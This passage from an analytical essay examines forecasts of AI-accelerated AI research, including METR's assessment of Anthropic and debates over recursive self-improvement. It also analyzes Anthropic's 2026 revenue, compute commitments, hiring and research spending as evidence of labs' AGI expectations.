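A steady doubling is thus enough to shorten Patel's old forecast to fit within his new one. This calculation assumes that research on learning accelerates as much as benchmark scores do, which METR did not show. It also leaves out any further acceleration, and Kokotajlo's argument depended on a lot of it.

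Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why doubling the pace of AI progress requires a larger increase in algorithmic progress, and a still larger one in research labor. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms contribute growth *a* and compute contributes *c*, doubling the total while *c* stays fixed means raising *a* to 2*a* + *c*, an increase by a factor of 2 + *c*/*a*. Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 fits a value of *c* between *a*/2 and *a*. She widened the range to between two and three because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Better algorithms come from researchers' labor and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't change, labor has to grow by the square of that factor, or four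 to nine times. She put the current labor uplift at perhaps ten times, since good ideas get harder to find, and noted that Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

That is still a speed-up of human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR reported no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

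METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders must therefore take the central conclusion largely on METR's word. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objected that Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", while privately reporting a central estimate just below two and calling a higher figure plausible. Anthropic's public statement was, if anything, more cautious than its private report, whereas Patel had suspected AI leaders of believing less than they said in public.

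### Who chooses what to measure?

Patel's new argument requires that a machine doing AI research can tell whether it has succeeded. On November 24, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responded to Cindy Wu, who had written on X that someone has to define a metric before an AI can improve on it. She argued that most of the work of making AGI is turning a vague goal into a score that a model can't game.

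Patel replied that good measures already exist. One is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which the first stage of training is designed to improve. Others could be how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that advances spread beyond the tasks that produced them. Google built the transformer for translation, and labs first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code. Amodei had given him a similar reply about varied tasks.

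Wu had also said that progress depends on data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, had compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because of filtering it and adding synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can do without expertise in any other field.

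The video game test comes closest to measuring what Patel found missing in 2025, but it takes hours, and his standard was an editor who understands the channel after six months. A lab that tests for that directly gets two results a year, so it needs a faster substitute, and choosing a good one takes judgment. METR has since tested models on this kind of work by having them design new AI evaluations, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This supports Wu, at least for current models. It is weaker evidence against a version of Patel's forecast in which people choose the measures and AI improves the scores.

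A month before Patel's essay, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a related objection in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expected models to become superhuman engineers within a few years and to make experiments far easier, but not to make the next models "dramatically different in nature". If human-like learning needs a different kind of model, faster engineering might not bring it any closer. Patel is betting that human-like learning needs only many more experiments of the usual sort.

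### Where learning on the job stands

Patel still thought that missing learning abilities held models back at work, as he had argued for a year and a half. He said so in reply to a reader named Jim, who used AI all day at his job, saw nothing like what the essay described, and asked whether Patel had a real job where he did the same. Patel said current models were worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, he said, "but it can't be my video editor."

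He no longer believed that the editor's job had to come first. He expected AI that is good at machine learning research to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the models at the end of that year to be generally capable in the way people are. His 2025 complaint and his 2026 forecast are compatible, so a lab could also have held both views all along.

In late 2026, continual learning remains unsolved by the standard Patel set, and his even bet on taxes has up to two years left. Forecasters who agree about the present still differ widely about what will happen next. Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online games store,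 by the end of 2027, but his median date for full automation is 2040.

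## What have the labs' spending, prices and hiring shown since?

In February 2026, Amodei was unwilling to risk Anthropic on two more years of tenfold growth. He told Patel he would "even guess that it bends somewhat this year". Growth instead sped up for several months. Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October and November, before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for July to September, about twelve times the figure for the same months of 2025.

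The growth rates below come from Nolan. The first quarter's operating loss follows from half-year figures in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | The same growth kept up for a year | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | – | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | 36-fold | +$1.0 billion |
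| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.6-fold | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion annualized. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have brought it to only $42 billion by mid-August, so Anthropic was well ahead of the growth Amodei refused to bet on. But that lead came from growth in the spring. In the third quarter, revenue grew at slightly less than fivefold a year, a pace that by Amodei's reckoning would have bankrupted a company that had bought enough compute for tenfold growth. If that pace held until the end of 2027, annualized revenue would be about $560 billion, a little over half of the $1 trillion needed to support that purchase.

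Nobody outside Anthropic knows why its growth slowed. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, suggested that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products might be nearing saturation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blamed a period when users disliked several versions of Claude while OpenAI's models improved, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

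### What buying late cost

Anthropic covered its shortage of compute by renting capacity at short notice. Rijo reported that Anthropic told investors its third-quarter loss came primarily from $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. It said the short-term compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

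In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the outside analyst Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that compute usually costs $10–15 million per megawatt a year, but that SpaceX, which had chips ready to use, was charging $25 million or even $40 million. These figures are his estimates. If Anthropic paid SpaceX's prices for all its short-term compute, it paid roughly $2.5–3.4 billion more in one quarter than the $1.6–2.5 billion the same capacity would have cost at $12.5 million per megawatt a year.

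So Anthropic had bought too little compute for the demand it got. It also lost revenue, possibly a lot, because it couldn't serve customers sooner. Still, the known cost is a few billion dollars a quarter, while the mistake Amodei was trying to avoid would have cost hundreds of billions. Compute bought late could even be profitable, since Dylan Patel thought Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million from each megawatt it used to serve customers, which is more than SpaceX's highest price.

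The shortage is very weak evidence about Amodei's timelines. Anthropic misjudged how much people would pay for the spring 2026 models, and a company could make that mistake whether it expected AGI in two years or twenty.

### Nearly $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic then bought much more computing capacity. In April it promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to five gigawatts of capacity, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. The same month it made a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for capacity starting in 2027. InterCapital put that deal at about 3.5 gigawatts, but Anthropic put it at five in its May funding announcement, which GIC carried on its website. By August Anthropic also had two gigawatts coming from the chipmaker AMD, Forkast reported.

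The SpaceX deal was more flexible. In May Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. More SpaceX deals followed, and by October they were worth up to $120.5 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic had also begun to lease equipment for its own data centers, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years.

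In November Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150–175 billion in expected compute payments (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). Amodei seems to have been right that Patel's guess of 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028 was too low. According to 22V Research (2026), Broadcom alone expects Anthropic to need five gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028.

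These are enormous sums for a company with $68 billion a year in revenue, but they are much smaller than the purchase Amodei refused to make. Some of the contracts run for as long as 20 years. Even if all $895 billion fell due within five years, it would average $179 billion a year, less than a fifth of the trillion a year in his example. Forlini calculated that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter. At that ratio, it would need about $370 billion a year in revenue to support $179 billion a year in compute spending. It would reach that in two and a half years if revenue only doubled each year.

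Contracts on that scale show that Anthropic expects demand for AI to keep growing fast, but an optimistic software company could sign them without expecting a country of geniuses.

The larger orders also don't mean that Amodei became more confident about AGI after February, because Anthropic could now survive a bigger mistake. Its revenue was nearly seven times what it had been in January, and Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand. Under Amodei's rule of staying safe even in the 10th percentile scenario, Anthropic can order far more when that scenario improves, even if the forecast for the technology stays the same.

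The risk he described in February remains. Kahn (2026) explained in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of this money no matter how much its customers use, while many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

### OpenAI's bigger bet

OpenAI had taken the opposite position in this argument. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end that year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. Its commitments were about 70 times that revenue, compared with about 13 times for Anthropic a year later.

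OpenAI may have ordered several times as much as Anthropic because it was more willing to gamble and expected to keep raising money. That is at least as likely as OpenAI having a much stronger belief in AGI. Anthropic's restraint was therefore a choice about risk, since a rival in the same market chose differently.

The gamble gave OpenAI only a small lead in capacity. Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI started 2026 with two gigawatts and Anthropic with slightly less, and that both would have more than five by the end of the year. He thought the two together were taking about 30% of the world's new AI compute in 2026 and would take 40–50% in 2027. He also said the labs rent most of this capacity from other companies.

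Opinion about which company had judged its orders better changed within months. OpenAI's orders looked excessive in June, when Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) said OpenAI was reportedly missing its own revenue targets and that Anthropic had overtaken it in business customers in April. By August, OpenAI's orders looked fairly sensible because its latest model was selling well. Dylan Patel by then thought the company might turn a profit in the third quarter, helped by its GPT-5.6 model and its coding tool, Codex.

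### Would a lab that sells workers charge by the word?

Labs charge most business customers by the token for the text their models read and write. When Patel questioned whether this could last once AI can do a whole job, Amodei said he expected it to, because the models keep improving and customers keep finding new uses for them. But he thought labs would also charge in other ways, such as for results or by the hour, since some tokens are worth far more than others. Advice to restart a computer is worth a few cents, while advice to a drug company on how to change a molecule might be worth millions of dollars.

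Labs still charged mainly by usage in 2026. According to Kahn, businesses that pay by usage supplied about $13.1 billion, or 80%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. Customers who value the output more can sometimes pay more for it. Dylan Patel said, for example, that the trading firm Jane Street had an exclusive contract with OpenAI for an especially fast version of GPT-5.6.

How labs bill is poor evidence about AGI either way, because a lab could charge by the token and still earn as much as a workforce does. In August Dwarkesh Patel guessed that a gigawatt might one day run a million white-collar workers. At $100,000 each, they would bring in $100 billion a year, or $100 million per megawatt. Dylan Patel's highest figure for Anthropic is already half that amount per megawatt, though neither man thought its models could replace such workers. Dwarkesh Patel's guess about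 how many workers a gigawatt could run is very rough, and he thought the answer looked "surprisingly low".

Anthropic's long contracts are slightly more informative. It offers cheaper tokens to businesses that commit to a minimum amount of spending over several years. A lab that was sure its product would soon be worth many times more would have a reason not to sell it years ahead at a discount, but a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in bills would want some guaranteed income. The amounts are also small, since in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned that quarter. The discounts fit Amodei's view that revenue was less certain than the technology.

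### Hiring people to automate work

Anthropic has kept recruiting, which would be puzzling if it expects AI to do nearly all intellectual work. *Private Company Research Note*, an anonymous investor sheet, put its staff at 2,300 at the start of 2026 and about 3,000 by the end of March. The sheet is a weak source, but such growth would be unsurprising given how fast Anthropic's sales were rising. In May, Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

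Amodei had explained to Patel in February why these two facts can go together. He described milestones in which AI first writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Later it does 90% of a software engineer's tasks, including testing and setting up computers, and then all of today's tasks. Even then, he said, engineers would have work, because they could move to managing the AI. He expected demand for engineers to fall by 90% only at a later stage.

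Suppose an engineer spends half the week writing code and the other half deciding what to build and checking that it works. If AI takes over all the writing, the engineer can finish twice as many projects. A company with plenty of ideas might then want more engineers, until AI could do the other half of the job too. Even if AI were two years from automating the whole job, a useful recruit could repay a year's salary long before then. Anthropic's annualized revenue in April was about $30 billion, or $10 million per employee, according to the same investor sheet.

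Hiring would stop making sense only if a lab expected full automation within months. A sudden hiring freeze would therefore be strong evidence of very short timelines, but continued hiring is only slight evidence against them.

### How much compute goes to research?

A megawatt of compute that serves customers pays for itself within the year, so a lab will buy it whatever it believes about AGI. Research compute earns nothing until later models succeed, so spending on it is better evidence of what a lab believes.

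Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Kahn put the cost of serving paying customers at $2.4 billion, or about 27% of the total, which leaves up to 73% for research and other uses. (Kahn also described $9.7 billion of research spending as computing and infrastructure costs, but that exceeds Anthropic's total compute expense, so it must include other things, probably salaries.) The split is approximate because a company can count some of its users' compute under other headings. But 73% is well above the 50% for research in Amodei's toy model, and above the 60% that Dylan Patel estimated for the labs.

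Most of a lab's research compute goes to experiments rather than to building the models customers use. Dylan Patel estimated that experiments, such as testing new designs and mixes of training data, use about 50% of a lab's total compute, while building the finished models uses only 10%. He said the first and largest stage of training for Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had gigawatts of computing capacity.

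An ordinary company in a fast-moving market also has to spend heavily on research, because customers can quickly drift to a rival with a better model, as Anthropic's third quarter showed. The amount of revenue a lab will give up for research when customers want the compute is more revealing. In August, Patel gave the example of a lab that has 20 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and raises the share it uses for training from 60% to 70%. That takes two gigawatts away from customers, and if each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the lab gives up $200 billion a year. He asked what its shareholders would say.

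Dylan Patel expected the labs to shift compute toward research anyway, a view he called "very non-consensus", and thought they had already begun. Anthropic was getting more compute every month but was no longer adding $25 billion of annualized revenue a month, as it had earlier in the year, so he concluded that more of the new compute was going to research.

This doesn't quite follow, because Anthropic's research share may have gone up by accident. If customers wanted less than Anthropic had expected, that would have left spare compute for research and produced a loss, as in Amodei's account of forecasting errors. Anthropic did make an operating loss that quarter.

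Anthropic's deals with SpaceX suggest that it did not have more compute than it wanted. It paid extra for short-term capacity, and although it could leave its contract in 90 days, it kept signing more deals with SpaceX into October, after growth had slowed. Either it expected customers to come back, or it valued research enough to pay well above the usual price, or both. Only the research explanation has much to do with AGI.

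Anthropic's statements to investors support the second explanation. The company warned that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its own safety policy, Rijo reported. Companies tend to include every conceivable warning in these documents, but they can also be sued for misleading investors, so the statement deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast. Mowshowitz interpreted the October filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. A lab with that plan has a reason to keep compute for research even when customers would pay well for it.

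Shareholders would struggle to stop Anthropic from turning away hundreds of billions of dollars in sales to do more research. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the shareholder vote and lets an independent trust choose most of the board. The decision would therefore belong mainly to people who say they expect AGI soon.
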